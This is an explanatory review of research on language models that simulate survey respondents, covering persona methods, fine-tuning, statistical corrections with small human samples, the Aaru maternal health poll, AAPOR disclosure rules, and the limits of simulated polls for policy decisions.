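*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) examines whether Mistral-7B, a small and now old model, lacks accurate information about groups or fails to use it. Robbani compared the model's internal representations of 169 groups, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, with the differences between those groups' answers in Pew surveys. In some parts of the network, groups with similar opinions had similar representations. Robbani picked the best of over a thousand locations in the network and corrected for that selection. The corrected correlation with the survey differences reached 0.63 for groups defined by age and party or by education and income, but was much weaker for groups defined by race and religion.

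The model made little use of this information. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved its predictions by less than 2 percent of their error. While the model was answering, Robbani also copied internal activity from one group's prompt into another's, which changed some answers. But the effect was clearest for a type of group that the model represented poorly.

These interventions show that a model can contain accurate information and still give inaccurate answers. They cannot explain exaggerated group differences, because Mistral-7B has the opposite fault, with answers that barely change with identity. Extracting the information directly cannot yet replace a survey. Estimates read from a single part of the network were 21 to 31 percent closer to the survey results than the model's own answers, but they contained almost no information about which groups were more in favour on a given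 question.

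## Richer personas, and combining simulated with human answers

If a few demographic labels produce a stereotype, the obvious remedy is to tell the model more about the person. Researchers who had no real biographies to use have had language models write them.

### Life stories

Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, collected about 10,000 first-person life stories by prompting models with "Tell me about yourself". They mainly used base models, which have had no post-training, because they found the opinions of post-trained models too skewed. They then had the model fill in a demographic questionnaire as each narrator. After matching the narrators to real respondents in three Pew surveys, they had the model answer the survey questions as those narrators.

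The paper reports improvements of up to 18 percent in matching people's answers and 27 percent in matching the correlations between them. It later gives the same two figures for the improvement from matching stories to respondents carefully rather than randomly. The gain over ordinary demographic prompts was smaller. With Llama 3 70B, the error in the answers was 3 to 10 percent lower than with the better of two such prompts. With Mixtral 8x22B, it was 5 percent lower on one survey and higher on the other two.

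*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) used much longer life stories. Base models generated these as answers to ten interview questions on topics such as childhood, neighbourhood, politics and health, while a second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or contained stray text such as computer code. The main tests measured how Democrats and Republicans see each other. On five-point scales, real partisans rate their own party about 1.6 points more favourably than their opponents rate it. Mistral Small produced gaps of 0.05 to 0.44 points with short demographic prompts and just over 1 point with life stories.

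These demographic personas understated the division between the parties, probably because base models respond only weakly to a demographic label. Most studies have found exaggeration instead. Life stories therefore correct for understatement, whereas most users of commercial chatbots will encounter exaggeration. When Kang and colleagues gave the stories to GPT-4o, using a method from earlier work, the gaps between the parties were close to the human ones, but the answers varied so little that the gaps were over 60 percent too large when measured in standard deviations.

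Kang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 87 percent, but its size varies widely between comparisons. On how partisans think the other side sees them, Qwen2.5-72B's error for Democrats fell from 0.061 with the best demographic prompt to 0.031, while its error for Republicans barely changed, from 0.080 to 0.079.

No survey answers went into the life stories, so a fair test of new topics is a subject the interviews did not cover, such as artificial intelligence. On a Pew survey about AI and human enhancement, life stories still cut Qwen2.5-72B's error from 0.076 to 0.019 and Mistral Small's from 0.183 to 0.094, again compared with the best demographic prompt. Pew ran the survey in 2021, years before the release of either model, so memorisation may partly explain the very low error of 0.019. The improvement is harder to explain by memorisation, since the model could have recalled the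 results under either prompt.

Using a base model to write the stories probably matters. Kang and colleagues found that post-trained models tended to write about young professionals in technology jobs, whatever demographics they were given. This may partly explain why invented details made results worse in Li and colleagues' study, and why life stories did not help in Jang and colleagues' Korean study.

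### Predispositions

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, from November 2026, tries to correct a flaw in simulated respondents, whose views on different issues are too closely linked. With ordinary demographic personas, their answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's answers. The highest ratio came from GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three models tested.

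Raising the temperature or asking for mixed views loosens these links, but it also makes each simulated person inconsistent. In a 2018 study by Coppock and colleagues, people answered the same policy questions twice, ten days apart, and 8 percent of their answers moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint. With these remedies, the figure for simulated respondents on the open model Qwen3.8-27B was 15 to 18 percent. A simulated panel would therefore show false changes of opinion.

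The predisposition method instead gives each persona lasting quirks. Besides demographics and a party, each persona has a level of interest in politics, a rating for each of six values, and a list of issues on which its views differ from those of politically similar people. One example is a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics and is more liberal than similar people on regulating banks but more conservative on taxes. The method draws these quirks at random and gives more of them to personas with little interest in politics.

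Two adjustments follow. The first raises the probability of each persona's most likely answers, so that the persona repeats its answers when asked again about as often as a person does. The second shifts the simulated percentages, overall and within each party, to match those from a human survey.

On 14 policy questions, Qwen's answers across different issues were then 1.10 times as strongly correlated as people's, compared with 1.66 times for demographic personas adjusted to be equally consistent. The method also did best on two other American surveys and with a second open model when compared at equal consistency. With GPT-6.1-Sol, it beat demographic personas only when the second adjustment used overall percentages without the party results.

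The gain did not extend to topics missing from the persona. When the personas included quirks on climate, bank regulation and infrastructure but not on veterans' care or taxes, correlations involving the two omitted issues were 1.53 times the human level, compared with 1.55 for demographic personas. Someone studying a new regulation could add a quirk about it, but the quirk would be random, so it would make the simulated public more varied but would not show how many people support the regulation. That figure still has to come from a human survey, and the researchers say their method is no substitute for one.

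Qwen's predisposition personas still overreacted to political messages, though less than its demographic personas did. News-style messages moved people's views on the subject they covered by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, but moved the demographic personas by 0.64 and the predisposition personas by 0.39.

### Fine-tuning on past surveys

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, changed the model instead of the prompt. They trained four base models on 3,229 Pew questions, each with the answers of 22 groups such as Southerners or college graduates. For every question and group, the training minimised

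> Σ hₖ log(hₖ / pₖ)

where hₖ is the share of the group choosing option k and pₖ is the probability the model gives to that option. The penalty is large when many people choose an answer that the model considers unlikely. A model therefore cannot do well by always predicting a group's most common answer, which is how simulated groups usually lose their variety.

The tests used about 500 Pew questions from surveys left out of training and 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between the human answers and those of the largest model, Llama 3 70B.

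| Source of the percentages | Pew surveys left out of training | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt, no fine-tuning | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| A second sample of people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Of the three repairs, this one has the best evidence of working on new topics. Compared with the best prompt for each of the four models, it reduced the error by 32 to 40 percent on the unseen Pew surveys and by 34 to 42 percent on the General Social Survey. (The upper figure in the paper's summary is 46 percent, apparently from a comparison with a weaker prompt.) The error fell about as much for groups missing from the training data, such as people aged 18 to 29.

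Even so, the fine-tuned model's error was still about three times that of a second human sample, and more training data would reduce it only slowly. Training on a quarter of the questions produced about three-quarters of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as many questions, or about 80,000, to reduce its error from 0.096 to 0.07. They also leave open whether the method works for combinations of traits, such as young Black Republicans. They recommend using it to pilot a survey, but not to replace the respondents.

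### Correcting the simulation with a small survey

All these repairs try to make the simulation more accurate, and none makes it accurate enough to use on trust. A statistical method called prediction-powered inference takes the opposite approach and allows the simulation to be wrong. The researcher interviews a small random sample of people, simulates those same people, and simulates many others from the same population. The average gap between the real and simulated answers in the small sample then serves as a correction:

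> corrected average = simulated average of the others + (human average − simulated average of the same people)

Suppose 400 people answer a question about a new regulation, and 52 percent support it. Simulations of the same 400 people give 66 percent, and simulations of 20,000 others give 63 percent. The simulation overestimated support by 14 points among the 400 people who actually answered, so the corrected figure is 63 − 14, or 49 percent.

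The correction works because both simulated averages come from random samples of the same population, so they have the same expected value. If the model overstates everyone's support by 14 points, or overstates only Democrats' support, both averages rise by the same expected amount and the error cancels, leaving the expected human average.

The version that Hullman and colleagues describe adds a weight, w, that controls how much the simulation counts:

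> corrected average = human average − w × (simulated average of the same people − simulated average of the others)

With w = 1 this is the correction above, and with w = 0 it is an ordinary survey. For n people and N other simulated respondents, the variance is

> variance = (σₕ² + w²σₛ² − 2wρσₕσₛ) / n + w²σₛ² / N

Here σₕ and σₛ are the standard deviations of the human and simulated answers, and ρ is the correlation across respondents. The best weight, and the variance it gives, are

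> best w = ρ × (σₕ / σₛ) × N / (N + n)
>
> smallest variance = (σₕ² / n) × (1 − ρ² × N / (N + n))

With unlimited simulated answers, the last factor becomes 1 − ρ², and n interviews are as informative as n / (1 − ρ²) interviews without simulated answers. If the correlation ρ is 0.2, roughly what Peng and colleagues measured for digital twins, 400 interviews are equivalent to about 417. If it is 0.7, they are equivalent to about 784.

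The next table continues the example, with 20,000 simulated respondents.

| Method | Weight | Estimated support (%) | Margin of error (points) | Worth in interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey alone | 0 | 52.0 | 4.9 | 400 |
| Correlation 0.2, full correction | 1 | 49.0 | 6.1 | 255 |
| Correlation 0.2, best weight | 0.20 | 51.4 | 4.8 | 416 |
| Correlation 0.7, full correction | 1 | 49.0 | 3.8 | 667 |
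| Correlation 0.7, best weight | 0.71 | 49.9 | 3.5 | 770 |

When simulated and human answers are only weakly correlated, applying the full correction gives a worse estimate than ignoring the simulation, because it adds the simulation's random variation to the survey's. Using the best weight avoids this, but improves precision only as much as 16 more interviews would.

### Why a good average does not help

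The model's average has little effect on the estimate, because the simulation is used only to adjust the survey result for differences between the sample and everyone else. In the example, simulated support was 66 percent among the people interviewed and 63 percent among everyone else. This suggests that the sample happens to contain slightly too many people of the kind who support the regulation, so the survey result should be lowered a little. The size of the reduction depends on how well simulated support tracks real support from person to person.

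Suppose a program ignores the personas and says "yes" at random 52 percent of the time. If true support is 52 percent, its topline is perfect. But its answers don't correlate with anyone's views, so they can't be used to tell whether the 400 people are typical, and the best weight for the simulated answers is zero.

If a model's toplines have usually been within 3 points of the truth, its next one may be useful, but only if the next question resembles the earlier ones. A pollster might object that not using this record wastes information, but the corrected estimate is valuable because it does not assume that the questions are similar. That assumption is risky, since errors in the same Verasight test were 2 points on presidential approval and 9 on deportation.

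The correlation is much higher than 0.2 on some policy questions. In Peng and colleagues' study, it was 0.61 for willingness to pay higher taxes for health care, which would make 400 interviews as precise as about 637. But ideology and party probably account for much of that correlation, and pollsters can already weight a sample by party and education. If the personas contain only the facts used for weighting, the simulation would add little. The gain over a well-weighted poll could therefore be much smaller than the formula suggests.

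Measured gains from combining simulated with human answers have been modest. Broska and colleagues, in a study cited by Hullman and colleagues, combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined data gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13 percent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human decisions. Krsteski and colleagues gained up to 14 percent using 100 human answers from each of two large social surveys. Simulated answers are cheap enough that even gains this small may be worthwhile. But Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has interviewed enough people to estimate the model's error reliably might be just as happy with the interviews alone.

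The method also cannot correct for an unrepresentative human sample. If the people interviewed are unusually interested in politics, the correction pulls the simulation towards their views. A variant by Guerdan and colleagues allows for unrepresentative samples if the researcher correctly models either who took part or how people answer. Small groups remain a problem. With 20 Black Republicans in the survey and a correlation of 0.2 between simulated and human answers, the corrected estimate for that group is about as precise as one from 21 interviews.

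### When resemblance is enough

Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers should choose between these approaches based on the claim they want to make. Many researchers show that a simulation's answers resemble people's on some questions, then use the simulation without human data on others. Hullman and colleagues accept this kind of validation for exploratory work, such as deciding which hypotheses to test, but they want human data and a statistical correction for claims about people, such as estimates of public support or of a message's effect.

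They argue that simulated answers can replace human ones directly only if two conditions hold. The questions used to validate the model must not have been in its training data, and the model's errors must not change the quantity being estimated. High accuracy does not guarantee the second condition. In a demonstration by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90 percent accurate gave an estimate off by about 30 percent, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. A researcher could show that the errors on a new question are harmless only with people's answers to it, which would make the simulation unnecessary.

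Researchers can partly solve this problem if they can list all the questions in advance. If a ministry has 200 possible rules to ask about, it can put a random 40 to the public and measure the model's error on them. Because the 40 were chosen at random, the model's average error on them is a fair estimate of its average error on the whole list, even if it has memorised some of the answers. However, this average does not show which of the other 160 estimates are badly wrong.

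Supporters of exploratory use can reply that few research decisions need an unbiased estimate. Someone with forty draft messages and money to test five has to drop 35, usually by guesswork or after a tiny pilot study whose results are mostly noise. A simulation only has to choose better than that to be useful. If it picks a bad message, the test on real people will show this, and only one of the five slots will be wasted. If researchers had to prove the model unbiased before using it this way, they would have to keep relying on guesswork.

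This is a good argument, and Hullman and colleagues accept that exploration carries less risk, but they question whether simulation leads to better choices. Cui and colleagues simulated 156 published experiments and reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, depending on the model. But the simulations also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. If one model had both rates, a significant simulated result would give almost no evidence about whether the effect was real. Ranking messages by predicted effect size is more promising, given the strong correlations that Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues found, though small differences in the ranking may mean little.

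The reply also doesn't account for the messages that researchers discard because of the simulation. They don't test those messages on people, so they don't find out whether the best one was among them. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish how they used simulations to choose their studies, together with the human results. Testing a few randomly chosen discarded messages on people would also show how often simulations lead researchers to discard a good one.

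## Simulated polls in policy analysis

In March 2026 Healthy Moms, Healthy Babies America, a campaign for better maternity care, published a poll in which the company Aaru used AI to simulate all the respondents. The *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) reported that 78.8 percent of Americans support more federal funding to reduce maternal deaths, 75.7 percent support longer Medicaid coverage after a birth, and 79.2 percent support paid maternity leave. Heartland Forward, the think tank behind the campaign, presented these figures as evidence that the public was ready to act.

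According to a note at the end, Aaru simulated "thousands of individuals" from demographic and behavioural data. The campaign calls Aaru's data "exceptionally accurate" but gives no exact number, question wording, model, margin of error or comparison with human answers. It also reports that nearly 60 percent of respondents have had complications in pregnancy or childbirth, or know someone close who has. Simulated respondents have no such experiences or relationships, so this figure is a model's estimate of how common complications are. Morris and Leff's simulation was badly wrong on a similar question, about people's own experience of getting health care.

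The news site Axios first reported the figures as the views of American adults. It later added a note that Aaru is an AI simulation firm, as Tangermann recounts in *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*

In July the same campaign commissioned a poll of real people. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports its dates, its sample of 1,001 registered voters and its 3-point margin of error. Thirteen of 15 proposals had at least 80 percent support. This looks similar to the simulated result, but the questions and population were different, so the second poll neither confirms nor refutes the first. It is also easy to guess without a simulation that most people favour better care for mothers.

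### Other buyers and sellers

Aaru has competitors. The poll aggregator 50+1 (2026) reports that Simile raised $100 million in February 2026 to predict human behaviour, and that the survey firm Qualtrics now lets clients combine simulated and human panels. YouGov (2026), one of the largest pollsters, sells a product in which AI twins answer immediately and live panel members validate the answers within 30 minutes.

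Campaigns rarely publish their private research, so outsiders don't know how much of it is simulated. A campaign strategist quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Using AI in politics* (2023) said that answers from synthetic focus groups of swing voters were indistinguishable from real people's. But models can sound like voters much more easily than they can predict them. Allen Porter's *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), written for campaign professionals, argues that this gap is the main danger, because a campaign would ignore a ridiculous answer but may act on a plausible one.

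The polling company Ipsos created AI personas from demographic data on five constituencies during a British general election, according to the University of Surrey's *CAQDAS Webinar Summary*. In Ipsos' *Marginal Moments*, four of the five personas switched to a candidate from a different party after the prompt gave them local candidates' statements, which many real voters never see. Ipsos recommends the personas mainly for early creative work.

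There is little evidence that governments use simulated polls. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on language-model agents as stand-ins for people, but that was research on the method and involved no policy decision. Slides on the website of the US National Academies report that adding 10,000 model answers to 100 human ones improved precision by about 15 percent, but the subject was diet. Ministries may be buying simulations through consultants without announcing it, so the lack of published cases is weak evidence that governments don't use them.

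### Disclosure rules

In June 2026 the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, amended its rules. Under *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (AAPOR, 2026), researchers should not use "poll" or "survey" for data created by AI. They have to identify simulated cases and report how they generated them, the number of human responses and how the AI's output was validated. The maternal health release came out three months before the change, but its title would now break the rule on "poll" and "survey".

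AAPOR expects every opinion researcher to follow the Code, but a complaint has little consequence for a software company that never joined. The required disclosures also do not expressly include the model's version, the number of set-ups the researcher tried, or the size of past errors, which are among the things a reader most needs to know. Cummins's 252 set-ups gave correlations ranging from negative to very strong, and a seller could comply with the Code without disclosing such variation.

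In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, an AAPOR task force (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) describes synthetic responses as still relatively uncommon and sees serious risks in using them beyond clearly labelled pretests, pilots and exploratory work. It also warns against assuming that success on one task, or with one version of a model, will carry over to the next.

### The case for predicting opinion

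Supporters of simulated polls can fairly point out that surveys of real people have problems too. A good survey takes weeks and is expensive, and fewer people agree to take part than once did. Cheap online polls attract fake respondents. In a Pew Research Center *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, the center's head of methods, calculates that someone running five bot accounts could earn $30,000 a month from surveys that pay a dollar each. Pew responds by recruiting people at random by post, which is expensive. For a small agency with two weeks and no research budget, the alternative to a simulated poll is probably to consult nobody.

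Schneier on Security's *Using AI for Political Polling* (2024) also lists things that simulation allows and surveys don't: asking about issues no one has discussed before, studying populations too small to poll, and immediately following up on a respondent's reasoning. A version of the essay from Harvard's Ash Center says that accuracy is not guaranteed, but predicts that the model will often anticipate answers at least as well as a human political expert. Comparing the model with an expert is right for a minister whose other source is an adviser's hunch.

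This case is weakest for small populations, because simulations have often failed for rare groups. The follow-up answers also need care, because a simulated opponent of a rule can always give a reason, but that reason is also generated text and may differ from the reasons real opponents have.

### The case for asking people

Kennedy's main objection is that the point of polling is to ask people about their own lives and give them a voice in politics. She expects that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but that would not remove the objection. Pew's policy follows from this view. Deane (2026) states in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that real people answer Pew's surveys and that Pew does not use AI to create or model synthetic public opinion. It does use AI to write code and to sort written answers into categories. Kennedy says Pew has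 simulated respondents only as an experiment.

In *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*, NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, calls high-quality human data essential to trustworthy research. The social research firm Verian warns that relying on synthetic samples in public-sector work could undermine the research's integrity and democratic value. 50+1 excludes simulated polls from its polling averages, including polls that mix human and simulated respondents, because it can't tell how much new information they contain and because several simulations may share the same errors.

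NORC and Verian, like Pew, have an interest in this argument because they depend on human surveys, but it is still a good one. A ministry could learn what to expect from an accurate prediction, but it could not justifiably say that it had consulted the public. Using simulated polls also risks circularity. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns, worries that leaders will learn from AI what the public thinks and then reflect it back to the public. Later polls and models would pick up the result.

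### Measurement or forecast

Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. A measurement must be tied to something that exists and can be quantified, while a forecast concerns an outcome that has not happened yet. Forecasting an election doesn't require talking to voters, since economic growth and the president's approval rating may be enough. Pollsters already use models to correct for people who don't respond.

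This helps the supporters' case for elections, where a forecast can eventually be checked against the vote count. Most policy attitudes are never put to a vote, so a simulated figure for a new rule can be checked only against a human survey. A ministry that skips the survey never learns whether the forecast was accurate.

Recht also questions conventional polls, since he thinks nobody has satisfactorily explained what a survey percentage represents. People answer questions about rules they had never heard of a minute earlier, and different wording can change their answers. But a survey does record how a known number of people answered a particular question. Weatherby and Recht, in *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, call the Aaru findings "made up". The respondents were made up, though the percentages could still be close to the truth.

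### Checks before and during use

In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) propose three cheap checks to run before paying for a large human comparison. They tried the checks on models that are now long out of date, asking them to rate how harmful various claims might be while answering as men, as women or neutrally.

One check is simple arithmetic. In a population of men and women, the overall average has to lie between the two groups' averages:

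> overall average = q × men's average + (1 − q) × women's average, with q between 0 and 1

If simulated support is 50 percent among men and 60 percent among women, overall support must fall between those figures, so an overall figure of 65 percent means at least one of the three numbers is wrong. Only 20 percent of the 64 combinations of model, prompt and topic passed this consistency check. The prompts may be part of the reason, because a model asked for a neutral view might give an impartial answer instead of an average one.

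Another check repeats the same prompt after a model update. Between the June 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, simulated men's ratings of claims about Black Americans rose by about 2 points. The last check compares the simulation with what the organisation already knows. Men and women should agree on statements such as "A circle is round" and differ somewhat on abortion. The GPT-3.5 versions produced gender gaps on the obvious statements, GPT-4 and Llama 3 produced almost none on abortion, and no model passed every check.

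These checks are more useful for ruling out a simulation than for validating one. A model that exaggerates the gap between Democrats and Republicans would easily pass the last check, because everyone expects a gap. The same check would also rule out a model that correctly predicted a surprising shift in opinion.

Novelli and colleagues set conditions for political parties that want to simulate focus groups, but much of their reasoning also applies to a ministry. The conditions depend first on the purpose of the simulation. They require a human group whenever the aim is to learn how people make sense of an issue, however low the stakes. For comparing messages or options, the requirements become stricter as the consequences of a mistake become more serious.

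| Stakes | Example | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Internal exploration | A rough shortlist of messages | Prompted personas or personas based on data |
| Limited, reversible decisions | Drafting answers to common questions | Personas based on data, preferably adjusted after hearing from people |
| High stakes | Paid advertising or targeting | Adjustment after hearing from people, and a test on people before launch |

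The scheme is based on argument and has not itself been tested. Its weakest assumption is that more data about voters makes a persona more trustworthy, since Peng and colleagues' digital twins were hardly more accurate than demographic personas. Requiring human answers to the actual question is better supported.

Novelli and colleagues also warn that, because simulations are cheap, a faction inside an organisation can commission one after another until it gets the result it wants. They suggest separating the team that orders a simulation from the team that interprets it. They also worry that staff who stop listening to real groups will lose the skill of interpreting them, though they accept that a party with no research might benefit from simulation.

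### A majority of 54 percent

Suppose a ministry wants to know whether a majority supports a new rule. A company simulates 1,000 people and reports 54 percent support, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. The whole range, from 50.9 to 57.1 percent, is above half, so a majority appears to support the rule.

But that margin covers only the chance variation between one set of simulated answers and another. If the model is off by 6 points on this kind of rule, true support is either 48 or 60 percent, depending on whether the model overstates or understates it. An error of that size is realistic, since the better simulations by Verasight and by Shor and colleagues missed by an average of 7 to 8 points on policy questions.

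With p for simulated support and n for the number of simulated respondents:

> reported margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)
>
> typical total error = √(p(1 − p) / n + systematic error²)

| Simulated respondents | Reported margin of error (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 6.0 |

A larger simulation makes the report look more precise but barely reduces the ministry's uncertainty. Averaging several simulations may not help much either, because they can all be biased in the same direction.

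The 54 percent figure is still informative. Suppose the company's past errors on similar questions averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 6 points. With no other information, there is about a 75 percent chance that the true figure is above 50 percent. The simulation is as informative as a random sample of about 69 people (0.25 / 0.06²), whether it contains a thousand simulated respondents or a million.

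Now the ministry interviews 400 people chosen at random, and 49 percent support the rule. The margin of error is 4.9 points, so support is probably between 44 and 54 percent. The ministry now knows that opinion is fairly evenly divided and that it can't safely claim a majority. Combining this result with the simulation's, weighting each by its precision, gives 49.7 percent with a margin of 4.5 points, so the simulation barely changes the answer. If the company also simulates the same 400 people, the ministry can use the difference between the simulated and real answers to correct the simulation. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) studies this kind of correction.

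A sample of 400 is enough to expose a large error. If only 40 percent had supported the rule, the ministry could have ruled out a majority. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true majority of 54 percent, the ministry would need about 1,200 interviews.

The ministry should also check whether the 54 percent is a share of the whole public or only of people with an opinion. Simulated respondents rarely answer "don't know". If 15 percent of real people have no opinion and 54 percent of the rest are in favour, supporters make up only 46 percent of the public.

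### What different tasks demand

| Task | What has to be right | Reasonable use of a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking draft questions | The rough order | Choosing which questions to pilot on people |
| Finding objections | That some people would raise them | Adding to a list for interviews |
| Estimating support | The level | A provisional guess until people have answered |
| Estimating subgroup support | The level in each group and the gaps between groups | Very little without human answers from each group |
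| Measuring change after an event | The difference between two levels | None as a measurement |

Ranking tolerates more error than any other numerical task, and GPT-4.1 ranked the Baltimore survey's new questions fairly well by their average answers. Language models may also be able to rank policies fairly well by their likely effects. Recht mentions new work by Eva Vivalt in which language models predicted the results of randomised trials with surprising accuracy.

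When a ministry uses simulated people to look for objections to a policy, a bad suggestion wastes only the time it takes to read. The larger risk is that the list will miss an objection. Novelli and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which simulated focus groups repeated themselves and soon ran out of new ideas. A long transcript therefore does not show that the list is complete, and the number of simulated people who raise an objection does not reliably indicate how common it is among real people.

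Most small surveys collect too few human answers to estimate opinion within subgroups precisely. A group that makes up an eighth of the population contributes about 50 people to a sample of 400, which gives a margin of error of 14 points. Smith and colleagues found simulated respondents especially error-prone for some groups, so the ministry would do better to fill the gap by interviewing extra people from the groups that the rule affects most.

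Measuring change is the hardest of the five. Porter imagines a campaign manager asking a model what undecided voters think the morning after a debate. The model has no information about the debate unless someone describes it, and its answer then depends heavily on the description. When Verasight added current news to its prompts, most answers became less accurate.

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) tests a simpler method, without personas. It compares daily predictions from 11 model configurations during the 2024 presidential campaign with five major polls. According to 50+1, every model overstated Kamala Harris's favourability, often by a lot. A constant overstatement would cancel out in a comparison of two dates, so this result alone does not show that models miss changes in opinion. But a company can update its model between the two dates, and the ministry would then see an apparent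 shift in opinion caused only by the update.

### Questions for the seller

A policy reader who receives a simulated poll should ask:

- How many people answered this exact question, and how did the researchers find them?
- Who paid for the work, and what were the full wording and answer options, including "don't know"?
- Which version of which model did the company use, and on what date?
- What did each persona contain, and did it include political party?
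- How many set-ups did the company try, and did it choose one before or after seeing human results?
- What does the same model answer without any personas?
- How large were its errors on the most similar policy questions, overall and for the groups that matter here, and did it fix those predictions before people answered?
- Does the stated margin of error include those errors, or only the number of simulated respondents?
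- Would the decision change if the figure were wrong by that much?
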